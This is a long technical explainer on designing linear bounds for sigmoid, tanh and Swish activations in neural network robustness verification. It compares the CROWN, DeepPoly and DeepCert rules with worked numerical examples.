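# Linear bounds for sigmoid, tanh, LSTM gates and transformer operations: designing them by hand and automating the work

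## How linear bounds certify a neural network

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about what a trained network computes. The most common is robustness, which means that a small change to an input, such as slightly darkening a photograph, does not change the network's answer. The verification methods that scale to large networks enclose every nonlinear operation between two linear functions, one never above it and one never below it, and do the rest of the proof with linear arithmetic. The two functions are called linear bounds, or a linear relaxation.

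Each kind of nonlinear operation needs its own pair of linear bounds. Experts derived these pairs by hand, often in separate papers, for sigmoid and tanh, for the gates of LSTM networks (an older design for text and other sequences) and for the attention operations of transformers (the design behind today's language models). More recent programs compute the bounds from the function's definition.

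### The robustness question

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is its prediction. Fix one input x0 and a distance ε. The verifier, meaning the program that looks for a proof, has to establish that every input within distance ε of x0 gets the same prediction as x0 itself. Written out, with c for the network's prediction at x0:

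> score_c(x) > score_k(x) for every other class k and every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε

A common measure of distance is the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), which lets each pixel increase or decrease by at most ε independently of the others. If the proof succeeds, x0 is certified at that ε.

There are too many permitted inputs to run the network on each one. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 images to try. Exact reasoning about the network's formula is possible but slow. For networks with ReLU, the most common activation function in this literature, finding the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction is NP-complete. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness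 Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons.

CROWN gives up exactness for speed, and handles a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepPoly, built by Singh and colleagues, also uses linear bounds, but it comes from program analysis, where researchers had long used similar bounds to prove properties of ordinary software. Most later verifiers descend from these two. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that generalises CROWN to arbitrary network structures, so that users can get bounds for a PyTorch model without deriving anything for its architecture.

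### Linear bounds and soundness

A neuron does two things. It adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, plus a constant; then it passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The sum is already linear, so only σ makes trouble. Suppose the verifier knows that the sum stays between l and u for all permitted perturbations. The interval [l, u] is the neuron's input range, and σ matters only there. Linear bounds for the neuron consist of four numbers (a_l, b_l, a_u, b_u) such that

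> a_l·x + b_l ≤ σ(x) ≤ a_u·x + b_u for all x in [l, u]

Bounds that satisfy this formula at every point of the range are sound. If the upper line dips even slightly below σ at a single point, any proof that relies on the line is invalid, and testing a million points without finding a violation doesn't rule this out. The four coefficients also depend on l and u, which differ at nearly every neuron, so a verifier needs a bounding rule, a procedure that returns sound coefficients for any range.

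A line that is sound on paper can also end up slightly on the wrong side of the function when a computer rounds its coefficients. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, and they point out that two earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are not.

ReLU, σ(x) = max(0, x), equals x on the whole range if l ≥ 0 and equals 0 if u ≤ 0, so in both cases the upper and lower bounds match the function exactly. If the range straddles zero, the upper bound is the chord u(x − l)/(u − l), the line through the function's two endpoints on the range. For the lower bound, any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 is sound. CROWN and DeepPoly both set λ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the function.

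### Back-substitution

The quantity to bound is the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. If its lower bound is positive for every rival, the input is certified. Bounding the margin directly works better than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the other between 0 and 2, so subtracting gives a lower bound of −1. Bounding the difference as one expression gives a lower bound of 1, which is enough for certification.

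The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Back-substitution replaces each output with one of its two linear bounds, which is a linear function of that neuron's own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Collecting the terms gives a new weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the procedure repeats until only the network's inputs are left. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) explains that this works because a linear combination of linear bounds is again a linear bound.

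Which of the two bounds to insert depends on the sign of the weight. Say a neuron's output h lies between L and U. Then 3h lies between 3L and 3U, but −3h lies between −3U and −3L, since multiplying an inequality by a negative number turns it round. A large h makes a term with a negative weight small. So to bound a sum from below, the verifier takes the lower bound of every neuron with a positive weight and the upper bound of every neuron with a negative one:

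> Σ w_j·h_j ≥ Σ ( max(0, w_j)·L_j + min(w_j, 0)·U_j )

An upper bound on the sum uses the opposite choice throughout. The choice depends on the signs of the coefficients collected at each layer, which can differ from the signs of the original weights.

The margin is at least a linear function of the input, w·x + d, whose minimum over the permitted region has a closed form. For the ℓ∞ norm, this minimum is w·x0 + d − ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + …), because the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that lowers w·x.

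This procedure needs each neuron's input range [l, u], which the verifier gets by running the same procedure on the earlier neurons, layer by layer from the front. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. It would grow much faster if each neuron had more than one lower and one upper bound. For a ReLU range that straddles zero, for example, both 0 and x are sound lower lines. Keeping both would be more precise, but every substitution would then multiply the alternatives, and Singh and colleagues show that their number becomes exponential. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, note that with exactly two lines per neuron, back-substitution also reaches the same answer as a general linear-programming solver under mild conditions, and much faster.

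### A network small enough to do by hand

The hidden layer below comes from the running example of Singh and colleagues, with a simpler output attached. There are two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1 (so x0 is the origin and ε is 1), and two hidden ReLU neurons:

> z1 = x1 + x2, h1 = max(0, z1)
>
> z2 = x1 − x2, h2 = max(0, z2)

Let class A have a constant score of 3.5 and class B a score of h1 + h2. The network predicts A at the origin. The task is to show that the margin m = 3.5 − h1 − h2 stays positive.

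With plain intervals, z1 and z2 each lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2. Their sum is at most 4, so the lower bound on m is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, and the proof fails because this bound is negative.

With linear bounds, the chord for a range from −2 to 2 gives h1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5·z2 + 1. Both neurons enter the margin with weight −1, so the lower bound on m takes their upper lines:

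> m ≥ 3.5 − (0.5·z1 + 1) − (0.5·z2 + 1) = 1.5 − 0.5·z1 − 0.5·z2

Substituting z1 and z2 turns the right-hand side into 1.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2) − 0.5(x1 − x2), which is 1.5 − x1. This is smallest at x1 = 1, where it equals 0.5. The margin is therefore positive everywhere in the region, so the input is certified.

The interval bound was looser because it allowed h1 and h2 to both equal 2 at once. In the network, h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1. The linear bounds keep x2 in the expression, so its two occurrences cancel. They are still not exact, because h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, which makes the true minimum of the margin 1.5, and the linear bound is 1 below that. The gap comes from the chords. At x1 = x2 = 1, for instance, z2 and h2 are both 0, but the chord above h2 gives 1. The bound used only the upper lines of the two neurons. Whether a neuron's upper or lower line matters depends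 on the rest of the network, which a bounding rule for a single neuron doesn't take into account.

### What a failed proof means

If the constant score of class A drops from 3.5 to 2.5 and nothing else changes, the true minimum of the margin is 0.5, so the network still predicts A on the whole region. But the linear bound is −0.5, so the verifier cannot prove that the network is robust. The negative value comes from the chords, since no input in the region has a margin below 0.5.

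In general, a lower bound at or below zero means either that some permitted input changes the prediction or that the bounds are too loose. The verifier can't distinguish the two, so Kern and colleagues write that in this case "no conclusions can be drawn". Showing that a network is vulnerable requires finding an input that it misclassifies. Attack algorithms search for such inputs, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist. For a given x0, the real threshold lies between the largest ε at which a verifier succeeds and the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds.

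So loose bounds can only make a network look less robust than it is. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, warn of "a false sense of insecurity". Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show the size of the effect. They looked for the largest ε they could certify on 100 MNIST images, using a four-layer ReLU network with 1,024 neurons per layer. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives each neuron's upper and lower lines the same slope, certified an average of 0.00823 in the ℓ∞ norm. CROWN certified 0.00997, 21% more, just by choosing better lower lines.

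This also makes it hard to compare networks. On three-layer MNIST networks of the same width, Zhang and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.02576 with ReLU and 0.01182 with tanh. The tanh network may be more fragile, or its bounds may have been looser, and we can't tell which from these two figures alone.

Branch-and-bound methods, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes, can resolve an inconclusive result by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. In the example with the constant 2.5, splitting both hidden neurons at zero produces four cases. Within each case both ReLUs are linear, so no chord is needed, and the lowest margin over the four is exactly 0.5, which completes the proof. But each further neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with thousands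 of undecided neurons is impractical to verify this way unless the linear bounds are tight enough to settle most cases without further splitting.

### Beyond ReLU

ReLU is the easy case because it consists of two straight pieces, so that its linear bounds are exact on every range that doesn't cross zero and take one chord and one line through the origin on every range that does. The other common activation functions are curved:

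| Function | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) |
| Tanh | (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x)) |
| Swish | x · sigmoid(x) |
| GELU | x · Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution |

Sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and tanh from −1 to 1. Both are S-shaped, curving upward left of zero and downward right of it. LSTM cells multiply sigmoid and tanh outputs together, so bounding the product takes planes in two variables instead of lines.

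Swish and GELU are newer. Kern and colleagues list GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers among the models that use GELU, and LLaMA among those that use Swish or a variant of it. Many programs approximate GELU with a formula that Paulsen and Wang give as 0.5x(1 + tanh(√(2/π)(x + 0.044715x³))). The approximation differs slightly from the exact function, and soundness allows no exceptions, so a proof for one doesn't automatically cover the other. Swish and GELU are not S-shaped. As x increases from far below zero, both first fall slightly below the axis and then rise, so a bounding rule that requires the function to increase everywhere does not apply to them.

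## Hand-made bounds for sigmoid and tanh

A bounding rule for sigmoid has to return two sound lines for every range [l, u]. Since there are infinitely many ranges, an expert sorts them into a few cases by the curvature of sigmoid and proves each case once. The slope, σ'(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), grows until x = 0, where it reaches 1/4, and then shrinks. Sigmoid is therefore convex (its slope grows) to the left of zero and concave (its slope shrinks) to the right. Zero is its only inflection point, the point where it changes from convex to concave, so a range can lie to the right of zero, to the left of it, or across it. Zhang and colleagues use these three cases in CROWN, and Singh and colleagues use them in DeepPoly with partly different lines.

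The natural candidates for the lines are the chord and the tangent lines. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, call these the two-point form and the tangent-line form, and write that earlier work always used one or the other. (DeepPoly turns out to be an exception.)

### Ranges on one side of zero

When l ≥ 0, sigmoid is concave on [l, u], and its chord is a sound lower bound. The difference σ minus the chord is zero at both l and u, and its slope, σ' minus a constant, decreases from left to right. The difference therefore rises and then falls, so it never drops below zero.

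The tangent line at any point d in the range is a sound upper line. To the right of d, the curve's slope is at most σ'(d), so the curve stays on or below the tangent. To the left of d, the slope is at least σ'(d), so the curve falls at least as fast as the tangent as x decreases and also stays on or below it.

If u ≤ 0, sigmoid is convex on the range, so the chord is now a sound upper line and every tangent is a sound lower line. Both arguments use only the sign of sigmoid's curvature, so *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states them as propositions about any twice-differentiable function whose second derivative keeps one sign on the range.

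It is enough to prove that the upper lines are sound, because reflecting them gives the lower lines. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), a sound upper line a·x + b on the mirrored range [−u, −l] gives a sound lower line a·x + 1 − b on [l, u].

### Ranges that cross zero

A range that contains zero is the hard case, because both the chord and a tangent can cross the curve. For example, the tangent at zero, 0.5 + 0.25x, is not a sound upper bound on the range from −1 to 3.5, because at x = −1 it equals 0.25, which is below σ(−1) ≈ 0.269.

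Suppose l < 0 < u. A tangent that touches the curve at a negative d can't be a sound upper line, since the curve is convex around d and rises above the tangent. So d must lie between 0 and u. From 0 to u the curve is concave, and the argument for one-sided ranges puts the tangent above it. That leaves the stretch from l to 0, where the curve is convex. A convex curve stays below the chord between any two of its points, so a line that is above the curve at both ends of this stretch is above it throughout. The tangent is already above the curve at 0. The only thing left to check is its height at l:

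> σ(d) + σ'(d)(l − d) ≥ σ(l)

One inequality at one point therefore settles soundness for the whole range.

The left-hand side increases with d for d > 0, because its derivative, σ''(d)(l − d), is the product of two negative numbers. The inequality fails at d = 0, as it did in the example. So the tangent at exactly one point d* passes through the left endpoint of the curve, and every d from d* to u gives a sound upper line.

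CROWN uses the tangent at d* itself. The equation for d* has no convenient closed-form solution, so Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search. For the range from −1 to 3.5, a search that starts with all of [0, 3.5] would go like this:

| Trial point d | Height of the tangent at x = −1 | At least σ(−1) = 0.269? | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.505 | yes | left |
| 0.875 | 0.316 | yes | left |
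| 0.4375 | 0.265 | no | right |

Further halving leads to d* ≈ 0.49.

Any such search only approximates d*, and whether the approximate point d should lie to the left or right of d* depends on how the program constructs the line. If the program draws the true tangent at d, then d must lie to the right of d*. The formula that Zhang and colleagues print instead draws a line with slope σ'(d) through the left endpoint. If d is slightly too far right, this line is too flat and dips below the curve near d*, so d must lie to the left of d*.

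If u is small, d* can lie beyond it. No tangent within the range is then sound, so CROWN uses the chord instead. The chord is sound because, when d* is beyond u, it is no steeper than the curve is at u. Between 0 and u the curve is at least as steep as it is at u, and so at least as steep as the chord. Since the two meet at u, the curve stays on or below the chord from u back to 0. Between l and 0, the earlier convexity argument applies.

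The lower line passes through the right endpoint and is tangent to the curve at some point d ≤ 0. If d < l, CROWN uses the chord between the endpoints instead.

Zhang and colleagues put the extra run time for curved activations at only about 20% compared with ReLU. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the binary search with one tuned to the network's output bound.

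### DeepPoly's rule

Singh and colleagues' rule uses only the function's values and slopes at the two endpoints, so it needs no search. Here λ' denotes the smaller of σ'(l) and σ'(u).

| Range | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | chord | through the right endpoint with slope λ' |
| u ≤ 0 | through the left endpoint with slope λ' | chord |
| l ≤ 0 < u | through the left endpoint with slope λ' | through the right endpoint with slope λ' |

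If l = u, both lines are the constant σ(l).

The proof rests on one observation. Sigmoid's slope rises up to zero and falls afterwards, so on any range it is smallest at one of the two endpoints. Hence λ' ≤ σ'(t) for every t in the range. Adding up the slopes from the left endpoint gives the lower line:

> σ(x) = σ(l) + ∫ₗˣ σ'(t) dt ≥ σ(l) + λ'(x − l)

Starting from the right endpoint and going backwards gives the upper line:

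> σ(x) = σ(u) − ∫ₓᵘ σ'(t) dt ≤ σ(u) − λ'(u − x)

These two inequalities hold in all three cases. The chord is used on one-sided ranges only because it is tighter there, and it is sound because of the function's curvature, as in CROWN. On a one-sided range, the line with slope λ' is the tangent at the endpoint farther from zero, which CROWN also permits. The two rules differ mainly when the range crosses zero, where DeepPoly's lines are parallel.

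*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, traces the rule to DeepZ, an earlier verifier from the same group. DeepZ represents sets of values as zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope, which requires the upper and lower lines to be parallel. DeepPoly kept the rule, though its lines don't have to be parallel. The survey rates CROWN's bounds as more precise when the range spans zero. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) still builds on DeepPoly's version, repeating the case analysis almost line by line in its soundness proof.

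Both original papers contain minor errors in this part, though the formulas are unaffected. In their proof, Singh and colleagues give the wrong sign for the second derivative, although they have it right in their definition of the rule. Zhang and colleagues call the curve concave in a case where their argument needs it to be convex. These errors lend some support to Paulsen and Wang's description of hand-crafting as "tedious, error-prone" work.

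### Both rules on the range from −1 to 3.5

The endpoint values are σ(−1) = 0.269 and σ(3.5) = 0.971, and the chord between them has slope 0.156. The curve's slope is 0.197 at the left endpoint and 0.028 at the right.

For CROWN's upper line, the search above gave d* ≈ 0.49, where the slope is 0.236. For the lower line, the tangent through the right endpoint would touch the curve at about −1.41, which is outside the range, so CROWN uses the chord. The chord is less steep than the curve at −1, so it meets the mirrored fallback condition.

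The tangent at any d between 0.49 and 3.5 is a sound upper line, so we can also use the tangent at 1.25, the midpoint of the input range. Its slope is 0.173, while both DeepPoly lines have slope 0.028.

| Choice of lines | Lower line | Upper line | Gap at x = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 0.028x + 0.297 | 0.028x + 0.871 | 0.57 |
| CROWN | 0.156x + 0.425 | 0.236x + 0.505 | 0.18 |
| Chord and midpoint tangent | 0.156x + 0.425 | 0.173x + 0.561 | 0.16 |

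The gap is the vertical distance between the upper and lower lines. Because both lines are straight, the gap at the midpoint equals the average gap over the range, so it is a fair single number for comparison.

DeepPoly's gap is more than three times CROWN's. The curve is nearly flat at 3.5, and the rule gives the lower line this small slope too, even though the curve rises by 0.70 over the range. Two horizontal lines at 0.269 and 0.971 would have a gap of 0.70, so DeepPoly's lines are only modestly tighter than a plain interval. Moving the right endpoint further out makes λ' smaller still, and the lines approach horizontal. The lower line is also the exception to Paulsen and Wang's observation about the two forms. It passes through the left endpoint with the curve's slope at the right endpoint, so it is neither a chord nor a tangent.

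To the right of about x = 1.77, however, DeepPoly's upper line is lower than CROWN's, and therefore tighter. At x = 3.5 it touches the curve, while CROWN's upper line has height 1.33, well above any value sigmoid can output. CROWN's lines are still better over the range as a whole, but DeepPoly's could be better for a network in which inputs near 3.5 determine the final bound.

The coefficients in the table are rounded to three decimals, which is enough to break soundness. At x = −1 the rounded chord has height 0.269, but σ(−1) is 0.26894. Floating-point rounding is much finer, but Singh and colleagues found that an upper chord drawn from the left endpoint can still cross the curve before it reaches the right endpoint, and that this "happens frequently for smaller perturbations". On a very short range the curve and its chord nearly coincide, so a tiny error can make them cross. DeepPoly detects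 these cases and returns horizontal lines at the two endpoint values, rounded outward.

CROWN writes a line as α(x + β), which causes a similar problem. Computing β requires dividing by the slope α, and sigmoid's slope is nearly zero when x is far from zero. Zhang and colleagues advise computing the product αβ directly in that case.

### From sigmoid to tanh

Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid:

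> tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1

If a·y + b is a sound upper line for sigmoid on [2l, 2u], then substituting y = 2x, doubling and subtracting 1 gives 4a·x + 2b − 1, a sound upper line for tanh on [l, u]. Lower lines convert the same way. The worked example therefore also gives bounds for tanh on the range from −0.5 to 1.75. The chord's slope becomes 4 × 0.156 = 0.62, the limiting tangent point moves from 0.49 to about 0.24, and every vertical gap between line and curve doubles.

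A verifier can also apply the case analysis to tanh directly, without this conversion, because tanh is convex left of zero and concave right of it. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(x). Singh and colleagues state their rule for any increasing, twice-differentiable function with this curvature, and Zhang and colleagues also apply theirs to arctan.

### Why Swish needs a new derivation

The derivations above use three facts about sigmoid. First, its only inflection point is at a known place, so the verifier can determine which case applies from the signs of l and u. Second, its slope has a known formula, which both rules evaluate at run time. Third, it increases everywhere. The proofs for the lines don't use this third fact, but DeepPoly relies on it when it records σ(l) and σ(u) as the neuron's smallest and largest possible outputs.

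Swish, x·σ(x), has a slope formula too:

> swish'(x) = σ(x)(1 + x(1 − σ(x)))

The other two facts do not hold for Swish. Its slope is zero at about x = −1.28, where it has its minimum of about −0.28. Its second derivative is zero when x·tanh(x/2) = 2, which has solutions at about −2.40 and 2.40. Swish is convex between these two points and concave outside them.

Applying the sigmoid rules to Swish produces unsound lines. On the range from 0 to 2, CROWN's case for l ≥ 0 uses the chord as the lower line, but Swish is convex there, so the chord lies above the function. At x = 1, the chord has height 0.88 and Swish is 0.73.

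DeepPoly's rule fails for Swish on the range from −4 to 0. The slopes at the endpoints are −0.053 and 0.5, so the rule sets λ' to the smaller one, −0.053. But the slope falls to about −0.10 at x = −2.40, so the smallest slope is not at an endpoint. At x = −1.5, the supposed lower line is at −0.20, above Swish at −0.27. The output range is also wrong, because the interval between the endpoint values, −0.07 and 0, leaves out the minimum.

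An expert can fix this for Swish, but has to redo the case analysis from the curvature. Two inflection points divide the axis into three regions, so l and u can fall into them in six different ways, compared with three for sigmoid. Some of the new cases also need new conditions. If the range crosses both inflection points, a lower line can touch the curve in the convex middle, but it must then be checked at both l and u. This is because the curve is concave on both outer stretches, and a concave curve is only certain to stay above a line if it does so at both ends of the stretch. Sigmoid needed only one check. Each case also needs its own soundness proof, search for tangent points and rounding analysis. The alternative, which auto_LiRPA uses, is to treat Swish as the product of x and σ(x) and combine existing bounds for the two parts, which gives somewhat looser bounds.

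HardSigmoid, a close relative of sigmoid, replaces the S-curve with three straight pieces, the first flat at 0, the second rising and the third flat at 1. According to *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), the literature contained no DeepPoly rule for it that is sound on every range. HardSigmoid violates two of Singh and colleagues' conditions because its slope is undefined at the corners and it doesn't rise on the flat pieces. Their integral argument would still work if λ' took the smaller of the two slopes whenever an endpoint fell on a corner.

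## What "tight" means, and how loose expert bounds have been

A sound line can still be far from the function it bounds. For example, horizontal lines at 0 and 1 are sound for sigmoid on every range but almost useless. Researchers therefore also want tight bounds, but they use "tight" for three different properties. Lines are tight at a single neuron if they leave little area between themselves and the activation function. The lines of a whole network are tight if back-substitution through them gives the best output bound that lines can give. A verifier can also bound several neurons together with one inequality, which can be tighter than any choice of separate lines.

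### The area criterion

Take an upper line a·x + b on the range [l, u], and let m = (l + u)/2 be the midpoint. The area under the line is

> ∫ₗᵘ (a·x + b) dx = (u − l)(a·m + b)

The area under an upper line is the width of the range times the line's height at the midpoint m. The area under the activation function doesn't depend on the line, so the area between the line and the function is smallest when the line is as low as possible at m. Similarly, a lower line should be as high as possible at m.

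A sound upper line can't go below the activation function's concave envelope at any point. The envelope is the smallest concave function that never drops below the activation function, and it has the shape of a string pulled tight over the graph. If a sound upper line did go below the envelope, the lower of the two at each point would form a concave function that still never drops below the activation function but is smaller than the envelope, which contradicts the definition. Since the envelope is concave, some line touches it at m and stays on or above it everywhere else, and that line has the least area.

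*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) derives the upper envelope of the sigmoid on a range [l, u] that crosses zero. The envelope is a straight line from the left endpoint of the curve to the limiting tangent point d*, then the curve itself from d* to u. If d* is beyond u, the envelope is the chord. So the best upper line is the tangent at the midpoint m if m is to the right of d*, CROWN's line through the left endpoint if d* is between m and u, and the chord if d* is beyond u.

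On the range from −1 to 3.5, m is 1.25 and d* is about 0.49, so the midpoint tangent is the best upper line. The chord with the midpoint tangent, one of the three pairs compared earlier, is therefore the tightest possible pair on this range, with an average gap of 0.157.

The midpoint formula also explains how CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lower line λx for ReLU. The line's height at the midpoint m is λm, which is highest at λ = 1 if m is positive and at λ = 0 if m is negative. If the range is symmetric around zero, as in the small ReLU network worked by hand earlier, every λ between 0 and 1 leaves the same area, so minimizing the area does not determine λ.

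The same argument works for a function of several variables whose input ranges form a box. Each variable's average over the box is its midpoint, so the volume under a plane is the box's volume times the plane's height at the centre of the box. Paulsen and Wang give this volume as a longer formula in which each variable contributes a factor (uᵢ² − lᵢ²)/2, which is its width times its midpoint. The formula is linear in the plane's coefficients, so a linear-programming solver can minimise it. Their worked example for the range from −1 to 3.5 multiplies the slope by 6.625, but the correct factor is 4.5 × 1.25 = 5.625. They also tried minimising the volume between the plane and the function, and report almost identical results. In exact arithmetic the two objectives differ only by a constant, so any difference must come from the numerical method.

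### What better lines gained in practice

In *LinSyn*, Paulsen and Wang write that a recent paper had nearly tripled the precision of the best sigmoid and tanh bounds "simply by improving tightness". The paper they cite is Wu and Zhang's *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation* (2021), which introduced the verifier DeepCert. Wu and Zhang start by comparing the slope k of the chord with the slope of the curve at the two endpoints.

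If the curve is steeper than the chord at l and flatter at u, the chord is a sound lower line, even on many ranges that cross zero, and DeepCert uses the parallel tangent as the upper line. If the curve is flatter than the chord at l and steeper at u, the chord is the upper line and the parallel tangent is the lower one. If the curve is flatter than the chord at both ends, the chord crosses it, and DeepCert uses CROWN's two tangents through the endpoints. An S-shaped curve can't be steeper than its chord at both ends, so these three cases are enough.

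For sigmoid, the parallel tangent can be found without a search, because its touching point solves σ(1 − σ) = k, a quadratic equation in σ. On the range from −1 to 3.5, the tangent touches the curve at about 1.43, and the average gap between the two bounds is 0.159, which is within 1% of the minimum.

Wu and Zhang report a gain of up to 286.3% over CROWN in certified distance. The largest gain was on an eight-layer tanh network with perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels). There, the average certified distance over ten images rose from 0.048 to 0.185, nearly four times as far. Describing this gain as "nearly triple" probably comes from reading 286% as the ratio of the two distances instead of the increase. The median gain across all 18 comparisons with CROWN is about 96%.

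Even this median is a poor measure of how much the new lines help. Wu and Zhang built DeepCert on CNN-Cert, an earlier verifier for convolutional networks, and mainly changed the bounds for activation functions, so CNN-Cert is the better baseline. On the same eight-layer tanh network, with 100 images, CNN-Cert certified 0.176 and DeepCert 0.190, a gain of 8%. Most of the difference between CROWN and DeepCert was already present in CNN-Cert, so it must come from something other than DeepCert's new lines.

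Over 21 networks and three norms, DeepCert certified between 0.5% and 76.6% more than CNN-Cert, with a median of 12%. The largest gains were on residual networks, in which later layers reuse the outputs of earlier ones. Wu and Zhang suggest that this reuse makes errors in the activation bounds matter more. So in the like-for-like comparison, expert bounds for sigmoid and tanh were measurably loose, but by much less than a factor of three.

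DeepCert's bounds could also be improved. FROWN, an extension of CROWN, uses gradient descent to search for better lines at each neuron. On the eight-layer sigmoid network, it certified an ℓ∞ distance of 0.111, compared with 0.099 for DeepCert, but it took 5,211 seconds per image while DeepCert took 16.

### When least area loses the proof

Paulsen and Wang acknowledge that the area criterion is a substitute for what the verifier needs, which is a good bound on the network's output. They would rather minimise the width of the output range, but they consider this impractical because it involves every neuron at once.

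The substitute can fail even on a tiny network. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons. (This Zhang is not the first author of CROWN.) The margin works out as

> 7·σ(x1 − x2) − σ(x1 + x2)

Both neurons take inputs from −2 to 2. To bound the margin from below, the verifier needs a lower line for σ(x1 − x2) and an upper line for σ(x1 + x2). The term with weight 7 dominates, so for all the lines considered here the worst input is x1 = −1, x2 = 1, where x1 − x2 is −2 and x1 + x2 is 0. The bound is seven times the lower line's height at −2, minus the upper line's height at 0.

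| Lines | Lower line at −2 | Upper line at 0 | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least area for both | 0.0646 | 0.5273 | −0.075 |
| Tangents at the endpoints for both | 0.1192 | 0.6708 | 0.164 |
| Endpoint tangent below, least area above | 0.1192 | 0.5273 | 0.307 |
| The sigmoid itself | 0.1192 | 0.5000 | 0.334 |

Zhang, Wu and colleagues report −0.079 and 0.177 for the first two bounds. The values here come from the unrounded lines and lead to the same conclusion.

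The tangents at −2 and 2 leave an average gap of 0.342 on this range, over six times the 0.055 of the least-area pair, yet the network can be proved robust with the tangents and not with the least-area lines. Area measures the average gap, but the margin depends on the height of each line at the worst input. The lower line matters only at its left end, where the tangent touches the curve and the least-area line is 0.055 below the curve. Multiplied by 7, that difference is enough to make the proof fail.

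The mixed choice in the third row gives the best bound possible with separate lines, because no sound lower line is higher than 0.1192 at −2 and no sound upper line is lower than 0.5273 at 0. The best upper bound on the margin, 5.693, requires the opposite choice, with an endpoint tangent above σ(x1 − x2) and the least-area line below σ(x1 + x2). A rule that uses only l and u gives both neurons the same pair of lines because their input ranges are identical, so it can reach either of these two bounds but not both.

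On larger networks the effect is smaller but still visible. VeriNet, a verifier from 2020, uses the least-area lines, so DeepCert's are slightly looser by this measure. Zhang, Wu and colleagues ran both on 20 sigmoid networks with 100 images each. VeriNet certified a larger average distance on 13 networks and DeepCert on seven, and their averages never differed by more than about 3%. The researchers also compared the input ranges that the tools computed for neurons in two five-layer networks, one where VeriNet did better and one where DeepCert did. In each network, the better tool computed narrower ranges at most neurons, and its advantage grew from layer to layer.

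### Bounds that are "provably tightest"

Zhang, Wu and colleagues call a choice of lines network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any of the network's outputs. Finding such a choice is a hard optimisation problem when there are several hidden layers. The lines at one layer determine the input ranges at the next, and those ranges determine which lines are sound there. The problem is non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a choice that isn't the best, even though no small change improves it. The paper's title refers to two special cases that avoid this difficulty.

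One is a network with a single hidden layer, where the input ranges depend only on the permitted inputs. Gradient descent over the tangent points then finds the best lines, which give the bound of 0.307 in the example above.

The other special case allows any number of layers but restricts the weights. Each input's weights into the first layer must all have the same sign, and all later weights must be non-negative. For these networks, Zhang, Wu and colleagues prove that a fixed rule, implemented in their tool NeWise, is network-wise tightest. The rule minimises the area while requiring the upper line to pass through the curve's right endpoint and the lower line through its left endpoint. On the range from −2 to 2, this gives the endpoint tangents in the second row of the table.

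The proof uses monotonicity: under these conditions, changing one input moves all neurons in the same direction, so they all reach their smallest values at the same corner of the permitted region. The lower lines touch the curve there, so back-substitution returns the true minimum of each output. But monotonicity also makes the theorem less useful than it sounds, because running the network once at that corner gives the same minimum, and running it at the opposite corner gives the maximum. Plain interval arithmetic is also exact for such networks.

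The guarantee is also limited to each class's score separately. Bounding the margin between two scores as a single expression can certify more than bounding each score separately, but the theorem does not hold there, because subtracting one score from the other introduces negative weights.

Networks with only non-negative weights are also unusual. The ones that Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST but only about 40% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

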